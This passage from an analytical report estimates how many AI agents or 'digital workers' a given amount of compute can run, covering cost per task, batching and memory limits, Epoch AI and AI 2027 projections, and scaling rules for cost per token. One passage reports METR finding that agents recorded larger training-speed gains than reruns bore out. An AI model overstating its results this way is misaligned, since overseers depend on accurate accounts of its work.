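Dollar costs per human-hour vary just as widely. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord took these costs from a METR chart in December 2025. At each model's most economical budget, software work that would take a human an hour cost between $0.40 and $40, compared with $120 for a human engineer. Costs rose steeply near the longest tasks a model could manage. GPT-5 cost about $13 per human-hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, while OpenAI's o3 reached $350.

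These upper figures are probably too high. Ord suspects that the chart overstated OpenAI's prices, perhaps several times over. The method also counts the full budget for every task, although a typical success uses less than the hardest ones, which the budget is large enough to cover. In the METR results that caseymilkweed quotes, over 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human would have cost, but this comparison understates the models' costs because it leaves out failed runs.

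### Failed attempts and poor work

Someone has to pay for the runs that fail. If a model solves a share p of the tasks, spends c_s on each one it solves and c_f on each one it doesn't, then

cost per solved task = c_s + c_f × (1 − p) / p

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) shows how large the second term can be. On its 77 long computer tasks, GPT-6 Astra's runs cost an average of $101 for a task it solved and $664 for one it didn't. The total cost of about $30,600 implies that it solved around 47.4% of the tasks. The formula then gives $101 + $664 × 0.526 / 0.474, or about $838 per solved task, which matches the benchmark's own figure. An estimate based only on successful runs would be less than an eighth of that.

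Across all the models on the benchmark, the first hour of work accounted for 18% of spending and 58% of the solved tasks. Stopping every run after an hour would cut the cost per solved task by about two-thirds but lose 42% of the solved tasks. The runtime compute required therefore depends on how many failures the user will accept and whether the lost tasks matter.

Agents are poor at stopping by themselves. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on 500 real software problems. The models generally used more tokens on problems none of them could solve than on problems they all could. When a model worked on the same problem repeatedly, its most expensive runs were no more accurate than its moderately priced ones. The most expensive runs also involved more rereading and re-editing of the same files, so the extra tokens were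 often a sign that the model was stuck.

Work that an AI agent completes may still be unusable. METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) describes tests of AI agents on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It reports that when the agents' solutions were rerun, the gains were often smaller than the agents had recorded. The apparent progress of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 was noise. Even for the best models, METR judged only about 70% of the changes good enough for the contest's organiser to accept. If each change takes the same amount of compute, counting only the acceptable ones raises the compute needed per change by over 40%, not including the labour of the people who check them.

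### Longer tasks

Multiplying an hour's requirement by eight assumes that a day-long task is like eight separate hour-long ones. For an agent that resends its whole history at every step, it isn't. If each of n steps adds t tokens to the history, the agent reads a total of

t × n × (n + 1) / 2

tokens. With 1,000 tokens per step, a 100-step task involves reading about 5 million tokens. An 800-step task involves reading 320 million, although eight separate 100-step tasks would need only 40 million. Caching makes most of this rereading cheap, and agents can summarise their history to shorten it, so compute shouldn't rise as fast as the token count. But *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* attributes rising costs to this resending: the third hour of work took 51% of the spending, almost three times as much as the first.

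A harder problem is that an agent can run out of useful things to do. METR measures this with an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person make equal progress. In the training contest, METR estimated that each 1% gain in speed took about 16 hours of human work, and priced the gain at roughly $2,500. The agents' horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000. Two of the models METR tested in July 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, could produce small improvements more cheaply than people could, but at budgets above their horizons, human researchers made more total progress for the same money.

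On open-ended work like this, the runtime requirement depends on how much progress is needed. It may be low for the first 20 hours' worth of progress and infinite for the next 200, if the agent has already found everything it can. Experiments also made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, partly because METR gave the agents continuous access to a large set of chips. Including this experiment compute in the runtime requirement would greatly overstate the compute needed to run the agents themselves.

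### Why one average is not enough

The time a person needs for a task is only a rough guide to how many tokens a model will use on it, even within software. Bai and colleagues ranked problems by tokens used and by experts' estimates of how long a person would need. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.32, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. About 7% of the problems rated under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average problem rated over an hour.

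Compute use varies less between repeated runs of one task than between different tasks. Bai and colleagues saw runs of the same problem differ by up to 30 times, but out of four runs, the one with the most tokens typically used about twice as many as the one with the fewest. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found a spread of 1.34 times when agents repeated coding tasks with identical instructions. Repeating one task therefore gives too narrow an interval for the compute a whole job needs.

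Averaging headcounts across tasks can greatly overstate how many workers a given amount of compute supports. Suppose half the workdays that AI takes over need 1 million tokens each and half need 100 million. The average is 50.5 million, so 19 trillion tokens a day would support about 376,000 workers, split evenly between the two kinds of task. If a modeller instead calculated a separate headcount for each kind, 19 million and 190,000, and averaged them, the result would be 9.6 million, about 25 times too many. The more demanding tasks use nearly all the tokens, so errors in estimating their requirements affect the total most.

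Physical work may take even more compute to match. Moravec's paradox is the observation that seeing and moving, which people find easy, often take more computation than mathematics and logic, which people find hard. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, builds this into Restrepo's growth model by assuming that an hour of human cognitive work takes 10^14 FLOP and an hour of physical work takes 10^21. Bara presents this as a departure from assuming that all tasks take the same compute to automate, though the compute requirement in Restrepo's equation, α, already varies by task.

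The gap of seven orders of magnitude is an assumption, and the figure for cognitive work looks too low. At 100 billion FLOP per token or more, 10^14 FLOP is enough for at most 1,000 GPT-5 tokens, but GPT-5 used at least 100,000 on METR's hour-long tasks. Bara also gives a range of 10^15 to 10^18 FLOP/s for robot control. Given GPT-5's token use on those tasks, that range implies that an hour of physical work takes between 6 and 360,000 times as much compute as an hour of software work. Physical work probably needs more compute, but these figures don't establish how much more, and they leave out the cost of the robot.

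Bara's numerical example also has a units problem. The introduction puts the world's AI computing capacity at about 10^22 FLOP per second, but the example starts with 10^22 FLOP per year. A year has about 32 million seconds, so the example should start with roughly 3 × 10^29 FLOP. With compute growing by 22% a year, as Bara assumes, the economy would then have enough compute to automate the physical task in under six years instead of 92. But the example has only half a million workers. With three billion, it would take about 49 years.

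### Reporting an estimate

A runtime requirement is hard to use, or to check, unless its author reports how it came about. A usable report would do the following:

1. Name the tasks, and say who supplied the human times and how well those people knew the work. Times from newcomers make the AI look more productive than times from experienced staff.
2. Set a standard of quality and report the least compute that reaches it. METR (2026) calls the equivalent measure in money "expenditure at fixed score", and notes that it is finite only if the model can reach the score at all. Tests that give models generous budgets to find their best performance, as METR's time-horizon tests do, can overstate the requirement.
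3. Give the success rate, and include failed runs in the total.
4. List fresh input, cached input and output tokens separately, with the FLOP for each, and keep experiment compute apart.
5. Give an interval that covers differences between tasks as well as between runs, and name the model, its tools and the date.

In an example with invented numbers, experienced adjusters settled 200 insurance claims in one to three hours each, and in November 2026 a model settled 80% of the same claims to the insurer's standard. Including its failed attempts, the model used 6 × 10^17 FLOP per eight hours of adjusters' work, with a 90% interval of 2 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18. A company with 10^25 FLOP a day could then run about 17 million digital claims adjusters, or between 3 and 50 million given only the uncertainty in the compute requirement. The estimate would apply to claims like those 200, and people would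 still need to handle the 20% that the model failed to settle.

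## Counting the digital workers a fleet of chips can run

Counting digital workers requires knowing how many tokens a fleet of chips can produce, as well as how many each worker needs per workday. Advertised FLOP/s are a poor guide to token output. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated the output of all the Blackwell chips, then Nvidia's newest generation, that existed at the end of 2025. Running one model, they could generate 20 billion tokens a second if each request came with 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million if each came with 128,000. The same chips could thus support 40 times as many digital workers on work with the shorter inputs as on work with the longer ones.

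### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A language model handles a request in two stages. During prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and stores intermediate results for each one in a key-value (KV) cache to avoid reprocessing them. During decoding, it writes the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

Both stages need arithmetic, and both need data from memory. AI chips keep the model's weights and the KV cache in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory beside the processor. The memory's capacity is how much it holds, and its bandwidth is how quickly data can move between it and the arithmetic units. Since a chip can calculate and move data at the same time, Epoch AI takes the time for each stage to be whichever is longer:

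time = max(time for arithmetic, time for moving data)

Epoch AI calculated how long a GB200 NVL72 (a rack of 72 Blackwell chips) takes to read the weights of Kimi K2.6, an open-weight Chinese model with a trillion weights. At half a byte each, the weights take up 500 gigabytes. The rack can read 576 terabytes a second from memory, so reading all the weights once takes about 0.87 milliseconds.

In prefill, the chips read the weights once to process all the tokens of all the prompts in the rack. The arithmetic takes about 1 millisecond for each 8,000-token prompt, so with more than a prompt or two, it takes longer than reading the weights. In decoding, the chips have to read the weights again for every token. To write 1,000 tokens, they therefore spend about 868 milliseconds moving data, while the arithmetic for one session takes about half a millisecond. If the rack served only one user, its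 arithmetic units would be idle more than 99.9% of the time during decoding.

### Batching

Providers avoid this waste by batching, which means reading the weights once and using them to write one token in each of many sessions. Each session still has its own KV cache to read, which adds about half a millisecond per 1,000 tokens written. Providers can also process the next batch's prompts while the current batch is writing, so that the idle arithmetic units have something to do. With B sessions, the time for each of them to write 1,000 tokens is then roughly

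time in milliseconds = max(1.5 × B, 869 + 0.5 × B)

The first term is the arithmetic for both stages, and the second is the data movement. For a rack running at its theoretical speed, the formula gives:

| Sessions | Tokens per second, whole rack | Tokens per second, each session |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11,000 | 1,140 |
| 100 | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 870 | 667,000 | 770 |
| 2,000 | 667,000 | 330 |

Going from 10 sessions to 870 multiplies the rack's output by 58 and slows each session by only a third. After that the arithmetic units are fully busy, so extra sessions slow every session without producing more tokens. With 25,000-token prompts, the units are fully busy at about 130 sessions, because the model relates each token to all the earlier ones, and the arithmetic for that grows faster than the length of the prompt.

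Speculative decoding also produces more tokens each time the weights are read. A small model drafts several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them all in one pass. Epoch AI estimates that this triples decoding speed at a given batch size and multiplies total output by 1.6 to 2 once prefill is included. The technique helps only while memory bandwidth is the bottleneck.

### Stored context

Agents shift the balance towards memory because most of what they read is text they have already seen. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) reports that agents accounted for 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, compared with 1.4 trillion for people. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) replayed 393 recorded sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In its runs with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median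 request had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output.

Epoch AI calculated its figures of 20 billion and 500 million tokens a second by assuming that every prompt is processed from scratch. If the cache already held 95% of each 8,000-token prompt, the arithmetic time per session would fall from 1.5 milliseconds to about 0.55, while data movement would hardly change. The rack could then handle about 17,000 sessions, up from 870, before arithmetic became the limit.

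The cache has to stay in memory for as long as the session might need it. Kimi K2.6 stores about 35 kilobytes per token, so a session with 88,000 tokens of context takes up about 3 gigabytes. A GB200 rack has 13.4 terabytes of HBM, enough for the model's weights and about 4,200 such sessions, so it would run out of memory long before it reached the limit of its arithmetic throughput.

Quilici and colleagues showed how much memory capacity matters by running DeepSeek V4 Pro on eight-chip servers using either Nvidia B200s or B300s, which have 50% more memory. The model's weights take up the same space on either server, so the extra memory roughly doubled the room for stored context, from 22 million tokens to 43 million. While running 384 sessions at once, the B300 server had 91% of the context it needed in fast memory. The B200 server had only 73%, even with just 196 sessions, and it fetched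 most of the rest from slower memory. Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, doesn't fit on a single B200 server.

Software can waste memory too. In a test with another model, MiniMax M3, one configuration split the cache into four private pools. When a session came back to the wrong pool, the system had to reprocess its whole context, even if that was 300,000 tokens long. With 32 sessions, the system reused 29% of its input, although 96% was theoretically possible.

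### Utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that it achieves in practice. SemiAnalysis' *Model FLOPs utilization* attributes the shortfall to gaps between operations, waits for memory and for other chips, and imperfect batching. SemiAnalysis considers the share of bandwidth in use a more accurate measure of decoding efficiency, since decoding usually leaves arithmetic units waiting for data.

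To find realistic values, Epoch AI fitted its formulas to 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5, a closely related model. The chips achieved about 65% of their theoretical arithmetic speed and 30% of their theoretical bandwidth, and each step took a further 5 milliseconds. These losses cut the estimate for a GB200 rack with speculative decoding from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens a second.

If the same percentages apply to the example with 95% of the prompt in the cache, each session needs about 0.85 milliseconds of arithmetic and 1.7 milliseconds of data movement per 1,000 tokens. Without speculative decoding, arithmetic would not be the limit for any number of sessions, and the chips would use at most a third of their advertised FLOP/s.

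When memory is the limit, a modeller does better to start from measured output than from FLOP/s:

**digital workers = racks × output tokens per second per rack × 86,400 ÷ output tokens per human workday**

The 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. If a workday's worth of some task takes 1 million output tokens, a rack producing 400,000 tokens a second could run about 35,000 digital workers. But that speed is for prompts of 8,000 tokens. Epoch AI's global figure for 128,000-token prompts works out to only about 10,000 tokens a second per rack, or about 900 workers. The speed therefore has to come from tests that use about as much context as the job involves, and the same model used to estimate the tokens per workday.

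### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

FLOP/s can be misleading, so Epoch AI now has a separate measure for running models, the Inference Performance Index. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced the index in November 2026. The index also accounts for memory and communication between chips, and it rates hardware in equivalents of the GB300, a Blackwell chip with more memory than the GB200.

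Li combined the index with chip sales in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If the world's chips could run 10 million agents at the start of that year, a modeller who scaled by FLOP/s would expect 26 million at the end, and one who used the index would expect 46 million.

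Faster memory probably explains much of the gap, since Epoch AI estimates that the total bandwidth of AI chips shipped has been growing by a factor of 4.0 to 4.5 a year. Other measurements also show that newer chips have improved more at running models than in FLOP/s. Quilici and colleagues found that a B300 using 4-bit numbers delivered 12 times the performance per dollar of an H100 when running Qwen3.5. Older chips may therefore contribute much less to a workforce of agents than their share of the world's FLOP/s implies.

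A modeller who uses measured tokens per second for each kind of chip should not also multiply by the index, because the measurements already reflect the better memory.

### Many slow copies or a few fast ones

The number of agents that a rack can run also depends on how fast each one has to be. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) compares two results that the benchmarking group MLCommons published in November 2026 for the Vera Rubin NVL72, the successor to the Blackwell racks:

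| | 1,536 requests at once | 5 requests at once |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens per second, whole system | 48,929 | 804 |
| Output tokens per second, each request | 31.9 | 160.9 |
| Wait for the first token, 90th percentile | 9.2 seconds | 0.2 seconds |

The fast setting gives each user five times the speed, but the system produces about a sixtieth as many tokens in total. Suppose a task takes 1 million output tokens, generated one after another. In the crowded setting, each task would take 8.7 hours and the system would finish about 176 tasks an hour. In the fast setting, each would take 1.7 hours and the system would finish about three an hour. Each task would use roughly 60 times as much hardware time, which a company might accept for a step that delays an entire project but not for routine work.

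Most providers work between these extremes. Quilici and colleagues report that services for agents typically deliver the first token within 0.2 to 5 seconds for 90% of requests, although very long jobs can tolerate longer waits. Different hardware may also suit different speeds. EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026), a benchmark from a group that includes the University of Edinburgh, notes that the cheapest chip is rarely the fastest.

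A count of agents therefore means little without their speed. AA-AgentPerf, a benchmark run by Artificial Analysis, replays recorded sessions of coding agents to find the most agents a system can sustain while meeting set targets for output speed and the wait for the first token. It mainly reports agents per megawatt, because electricity is often scarcer than money.

Multiplying the number of copies by their speed gives a single figure that doesn't distinguish many slow copies from fewer, faster ones. A modeller who needs total output will usually prefer the slow copies, while one who cares about how soon a long chain of reasoning finishes will prefer the fast ones.

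### Epoch AI's estimate of the agent population

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, October 2026) presents Epoch AI's estimate of how many agents the world's new chips could run. Li and Bye count concurrent agents, defining an agent as one continuously running session of a model, regardless of how much work it does or how well it does it.

The estimate starts from memory because it is in short supply. Epoch AI calculates that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced chip packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies, the parts that do the arithmetic. Li and Bye took projected HBM shipments from 2025 through 2027, worked out how many GB300-equivalent chips they would supply, and multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run.

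With today's most capable models, this gives roughly 33 to 170 million concurrent agents. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, which needs less compute, the same hardware could support about 1.9 billion. Li and Bye convert agents into workers by comparing hours. An agent that never stops runs for 168 hours a week and a full-time employee works 40, so each agent counts as 4.2 workers.

| Model | Concurrent agents | Full-time workers, by hours | Workers if agents got 20% of the compute |
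|---|---|---|---|
| Most capable models | 33–170 million | 140–700 million | 28–140 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.9 billion | 8 billion | 1.6 billion |

Even the lowest figure in the third column exceeds the number of knowledge workers in the United States, which is about 100 million. The last column is included because the main estimate gives all the hardware to agents, but companies will also need it for training, experiments and other products. When Li and Bye estimate revenue, they assume that 20% of the compute serves paying customers, which they call conservative. The most capable models may not get even that share, because Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI.

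The choice of model changes the count by a factor of 11 to 58. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, calls the figure of nearly 2 billion an upper bound that assumes cheap models. A rough check suggests the figure is so high because each chip can run many copies of such a model. Quilici and colleagues ran 384 sessions of DeepSeek V4 Pro on eight B300 chips, or 48 per chip. At that density, 1.9 billion agents would need about 40 million chips. If the hardware supply is about that size, the estimate for the most capable models implies only one to four agents per chip.

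Comparing hours leaves out the speed and quality of the work. Li and Bye acknowledge that agents can work much faster than people and that the quality of their work varies. An agent running around the clock at 35 tokens a second produces about 3 million tokens a day. That equals the work of three people if it takes 1 million output tokens to do what a person does in a workday, but less than a third of one person's work if it takes 10 million.

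The date is also uncertain, because construction delays could keep memory shipped by the end of 2027 out of working data centres until later. The count could be higher than estimated, since the estimate omits chips made before 2025 and assumes that models don't become more efficient. Li and Bye also warn that there could be a glut of agents if demand doesn't keep up.

### The AI 2027 forecast

An earlier forecast had far fewer copies running much faster. In April 2025, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that by the end of 2027 a leading AI company could run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6% of its compute. Each copy would produce 500 words, or around 670 tokens, a second, four times the speed of the five-request Vera Rubin test.

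In the forecast, the leading company has the equivalent of 15 to 20 million H100s by then. Six per cent of that is about 0.9 to 1.2 million, so each copy gets roughly one H100's worth of compute. The forecast relies on large gains in algorithmic efficiency and on specialised chips for running models to reach such speeds. It measures the world's stock of chips by processing performance but counts copies using memory bandwidth. Epoch AI's newer work also uses memory to count copies.

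The two estimates differ mainly in their inputs and their measure of labour. Li and Bye assume current models run on all the hardware from three years of memory shipments and compare hours, while AI 2027 gives future models a small share of one company's compute and compares thinking speed. AI 2027's million copies would count as 4.2 million workers under Li and Bye's rule, or 210 million if also multiplied by their speed. Those copies use about 1% of the world's compute.

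So far, OpenAI's supply of chips has been close to what AI 2027 forecast for the leading company. AI 2027 estimated that OpenAI had 460,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and expected the leading company's compute to grow 3.4-fold a year, which implies about 1.6 million at the end of 2025. Epoch AI has since estimated 386,000 for the end of 2024 and 1.7 million for the end of 2025. The number of copies these chips can run depends just as much on how efficient the models of late 2027 turn out to be.

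### Common errors

The easiest mistake is to use a chip's peak speed as the speed it achieves, partly because a chip has several peaks. The GB200 rack's advertised speed is 10^16 FLOP/s per chip, but only for 4-bit numbers. AI 2027 rates the same generation at 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. A modeller who uses the 4-bit figure for a model that runs in 16 bits overstates the supply of compute by a factor of four. If memory delays also limit the chips to a third of their 16-bit peak, the count of workers will be 12 times too high.

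Counting each agent as a worker can cause a larger error. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* distinguishes tests of whether an agent can complete a task correctly from tests of whether the hardware can serve agents' requests. Capacity figures such as agents per megawatt come from the second kind, so they don't measure whether the agents complete their tasks correctly. Agents also spend time waiting for tools, for example while a program compiles. An agent that waits half the time writes half as many tokens as one that writes continuously at the same speed, and its stored context may occupy memory throughout.

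A modeller can also easily count the same chips for two uses. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents had to cover research, training and serving about a billion users. A modeller who converts the whole fleet into digital workers and assumes that research continues at its usual pace counts some chips twice. Chips already answering ChatGPT's users can likewise do other work only if OpenAI serves those users less. Adding up companies' fleets can also count chips twice, because Microsoft owns many of the chips that OpenAI rents. A total should count chips by owner or by user, but not both.

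## How the cost of running a model grows with its training

Developers usually make a model more capable by training it with more compute, and part of the extra compute goes into making the model larger. A larger model needs more compute for every token it processes. Many takeoff modellers estimate this increase with the rule of thumb that compute per token grows as the square root of training compute. The rule comes from a 2022 study of how to train language models efficiently, and recent models tend to use less compute per token than it predicts.

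### The square-root rule

A model's weights are also called parameters. For each token it processes, a model does one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Training also has to work out how to adjust each parameter, which takes another 4 FLOP. A model with N parameters therefore needs about 2N FLOP per token to run and 6N per token to train. Training it on D tokens takes

C = 6ND

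With a fixed training budget C, a developer can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, looked for the best balance by training over 400 models. They described a model's prediction error as

error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that even a perfect model would make. The second term shrinks as the model gets larger, and the third shrinks as it trains on more text. The error is lowest for each compute budget C when N grows in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, the exponent is one half, so parameters and training tokens should grow at the same rate.

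The researchers tested this with a model called Chinchilla, which used the same training compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla did better on most tests, and running it took about a quarter as much compute per token.

Chinchilla had 20 training tokens per parameter, which became the standard ratio. Setting D = 20N gives

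C = 120N²

FLOP per token at runtime = 2N = √(C/30)

For example, a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP can train a model with 10^12 parameters on 2 × 10^13 tokens. The model then takes 2 × 10^12 FLOP to generate each token. A run with a hundred times as much compute would train a model ten times larger on ten times as much text. Generating each token would take ten times as many FLOP, since this number depends only on the model's size.

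Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponent in three ways and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, which means that a model from a training run 100 times larger needs 8 to 10 times as much compute per token. An influential 2020 study had put the exponent at 0.73, which would mean 29 times as much. Later work supports the lower figures. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer et al., 2025) confirmed that α and β are close enough to keep the best ratio of training tokens to parameters nearly constant, although *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) noted evidence that better text lowers this ratio.

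Chinchilla took less than 10^24 FLOP to train, so applying the rule at 10^26 FLOP is a 200-fold extrapolation. Hoffmann and colleagues saw signs that the best model size grows more slowly at large budgets. If so, the rule overstates the compute needed to run very large models.

### How many workers the training cluster can run

When training ends, the developer can use the same chips to run the model. They got through 6ND FLOP during training, and each token now takes 2N. In the time that training took, they can therefore process

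6ND ÷ 2N = 3D tokens

Many claims that a large AI workforce could appear very quickly rest on calculations like this one. Suppose the 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP training run took 90 days. The same cluster could then process 6 × 10^13 tokens with the trained model every 90 days, or about 667 billion a day. At 4 million tokens per human workday, that is equivalent to about 167,000 digital workers.

Because D grows with the square root of training compute, so does the number of workers:

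| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Training tokens | FLOP per token at runtime | Digital workers on the training cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10^24 | 10^11 | 2 × 10^12 | 2 × 10^11 | 17,000 |
| 1.2 × 10^26 | 10^12 | 2 × 10^13 | 2 × 10^12 | 167,000 |
| 1.2 × 10^28 | 10^13 | 2 × 10^14 | 2 × 10^13 | 1.7 million |

The last column assumes a 90-day run. Doing the same training in 45 days would take twice as many chips, which could then run twice as many workers. The calculation also assumes that chips are as efficient at running the model as at training it, but they are usually slower when the model is generating text because they have to wait for data from memory.

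Davidson used this method to estimate that the chips that trained GPT-4 could run about 300,000 copies of it, each producing 10 tokens a second. Davidson then supposed that GPT-5 would have ten times the parameters and ten times the training data. Training it would take a hundred times the compute, and the chips used could run 3 million copies, as the square-root rule predicts. Ten tokens a second is 864,000 a day, so if a workday of labour takes 4 million tokens, the 300,000 copies of GPT-4 would equal about 65,000 digital workers.

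### Estimates of the first AGI workforce

*Counting AGIs*, the 2024 post that supplied several of the human thinking speeds above, estimates how many AGIs a developer could run if AGI arrived in a given year. For 2030 it assumes a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP lasting 100 days. Its answer depends mostly on how the cost per token grows with training compute:

| Assumption | Exponent on training compute | AGIs in 2030 |
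|---|---|---|
| Cost per token keeps the ratio to training compute that GPT-3 had | 1 | 7,800 |
| Model size grows with the square root of training compute | 0.5 | 20 million |
| Each AGI needs 10^15 FLOP/s, like a brain | none | 22 million |
| Cost per token stays at its 2024 level | 0 | 6.1 billion |

In every row except the brain row, one AGI means one copy of the model producing 13.3 tokens a second. The rows also start from different data, so the exponent doesn't explain the whole range.

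The lowest estimate, 7,800, wrongly assumes that the ratio of training compute to runtime compute per token stays constant. Because that ratio is 3D, this would mean never increasing the training data. A 2030 model would be trained on the same 300 billion tokens as GPT-3, when Chinchilla had already used 1.4 trillion. The second row is more realistic. It is based on a projection of how many chips a leading company will have, and gives 261 million tokens a second. Applying the 3D result to the training run gives about 280 million.

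A reader of the post objected that a company with AGI would use more than its own training cluster. If its AGIs could do any remote job, they would earn enough for the company to outbid other users for chips worldwide. The 3D result is better seen as the workforce available on the first day.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicts a workforce of similar size but gives no calculation. He expects that by about 2027 the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it at 10 to 100 times human speed. At the low end, a million copies at ten times human speed would match 10 million people. *Counting AGIs* uses a projection of 3.9 × 10^27 FLOP for the largest training run of 2027. If that run lasts 90 days, the 3D result gives 3.8 trillion tokens a day, or 380,000 for each of those 10 million people.

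That is more than the 240,000 tokens that Epoch AI assumes a person thinks in a workday, so the prediction is plausible if speed means how fast a model reads and writes, which is how Amodei measured it in an earlier essay. But if a day's work takes 4 million tokens, the cluster could do the work of only about 950,000 people. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also suggests that developers could run millions of AGIs within a few years, depending on how quickly compute grows.

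Leopold Aschenbrenner, in the Situational Awareness essay *From AGI to Superintelligence* (2024), used prices instead to estimate 100 million researcher-equivalents. If tens of millions of A100-equivalent chips cost $1 an hour each and GPT-4 Turbo's tokens cost $0.03 per thousand, the chips would produce about a trillion tokens an hour. Aschenbrenner assumed that a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, which gives roughly 200 million human-equivalents, and then halved that number by setting aside half the chips for experiments. If each digital worker instead used 4 million tokens per workday, the full trillion tokens an hour would support only 6 million workers.

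Using 2024 prices for future models implies that the cost per token stays flat. Aschenbrenner acknowledged the square-root rule but argued that better algorithms roughly cancel it out. If algorithms become S times as efficient, and the gain applies to running models as well as training them, then

cost per token is proportional to √(C/S)

where C is physical training compute. Model size grows with the square root of effective compute, C × S, but the efficiency gain divides the cost of running the model by S. If S and C grow at the same rate, the cost doesn't change. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), put the growth of training compute at 4.5 times a year and that of algorithmic efficiency at 3 times. At those rates, a token from the best model would cost 22% more each year. If none of the efficiency gain carried over to running models, the cost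 would grow with √(C × S) instead, which is 267% a year. Aschenbrenner's own view was that training gains carry over often, but not always.

MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that the gains carry over fully, and estimate that the number of copies developers can run could grow about 25-fold a year. Their figure is for a fixed level of capability, so it doesn't apply to a series of ever larger models.

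### Smaller models trained for longer

The Chinchilla ratio minimises error for a given training budget and ignores what it costs to run the model afterwards. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, instead fixed the quality of the model and minimised the compute for training and use together:

total compute = 6N × training tokens + 2N × tokens processed in use

Suppose a developer wants a model as good as a 30-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model and expects users to put 10 trillion tokens through it. Training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much text minimises total compute. Training takes 29% more compute, but each token in use takes 55% less, so the total falls by 28%.

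Meta went further with Llama 3, which it trained on 15 trillion tokens. For the version with 70 billion parameters, that is 214 tokens per parameter, and running it takes less than a third of the compute per token that the square-root rule predicts from its training compute. With r training tokens per parameter, the rule becomes

FLOP per token = √(2C/3r)

A higher but constant ratio of training tokens to parameters lowers the running cost at every scale but leaves the exponent at one half. The exponent falls only if developers keep raising the ratio as training runs grow. They have some room to do this, since Sardana and colleagues trained 47 small models and found that quality was still improving at 10,000 tokens per parameter, though more slowly than formulas fitted to ordinary ratios predict. But a small model trained this way is weaker than a Chinchilla-style model with the same training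 compute, so a modeller who assumes the lower running cost should also account for the lost capability.

### Other ways to lower the cost per token

Many developers now use mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. GPT-4 reportedly has 1.76 trillion parameters and may use about a tenth of them for each token. It would then use about 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP per token, less than half of what the rule predicts from its estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP of training. Mixture-of-experts changes the rule's exponent only if the share of parameters in use shrinks as models grow.

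The 3D result still holds for these models, because the unused parameters add no compute to either training or running. But all the parameters have to be in memory, and the chips need larger batches to stay busy. According to a forum comment on *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, each expert, or group of parameters, may process 8 to 32 times fewer tokens than the whole model.

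Distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, separates running cost from training compute more thoroughly, because the developer trains the large model but can serve the small one. If the small model has a tenth of the parameters, the cluster that trained the large one can process 30D tokens instead of 3D. The cost per token falls in proportion to the reduction in model size. The exponent falls too if developers shrink their models by a larger factor as their largest models grow. The small model may not match the large one on hard tasks, so a modeller can count its copies as workers only on tasks it can do.

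Lower precision makes each operation faster without changing the number of operations. A GB200 is four times as fast in 4 bits as in 16, so a cluster that trained a model in 16 bits could process up to 12D tokens by running it in 4 bits. This saving is nearly one-off because developers can't keep halving the number of bits, and it shrinks as they train in lower precision too. It lowers the cost of running a model at every scale but leaves the exponent unchanged.

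### Long contexts

2N leaves out the work of relating each token to the ones before it. In a model with Chinchilla's dimensions, this work takes as much arithmetic as 2N once there are about 53,000 earlier tokens. At 88,000 tokens, the median input that Quilici and colleagues found for a coding agent, the total arithmetic for each new token would be over two and a half times 2N. Many newer models are designed to reduce this extra arithmetic.

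Long contexts raise the cost per token. If context length stays fixed, they slightly lower the exponent, because the extra arithmetic grows more slowly than the number of parameters. If contexts get longer as models get larger, the exponent could rise instead.

### Reinforcement learning

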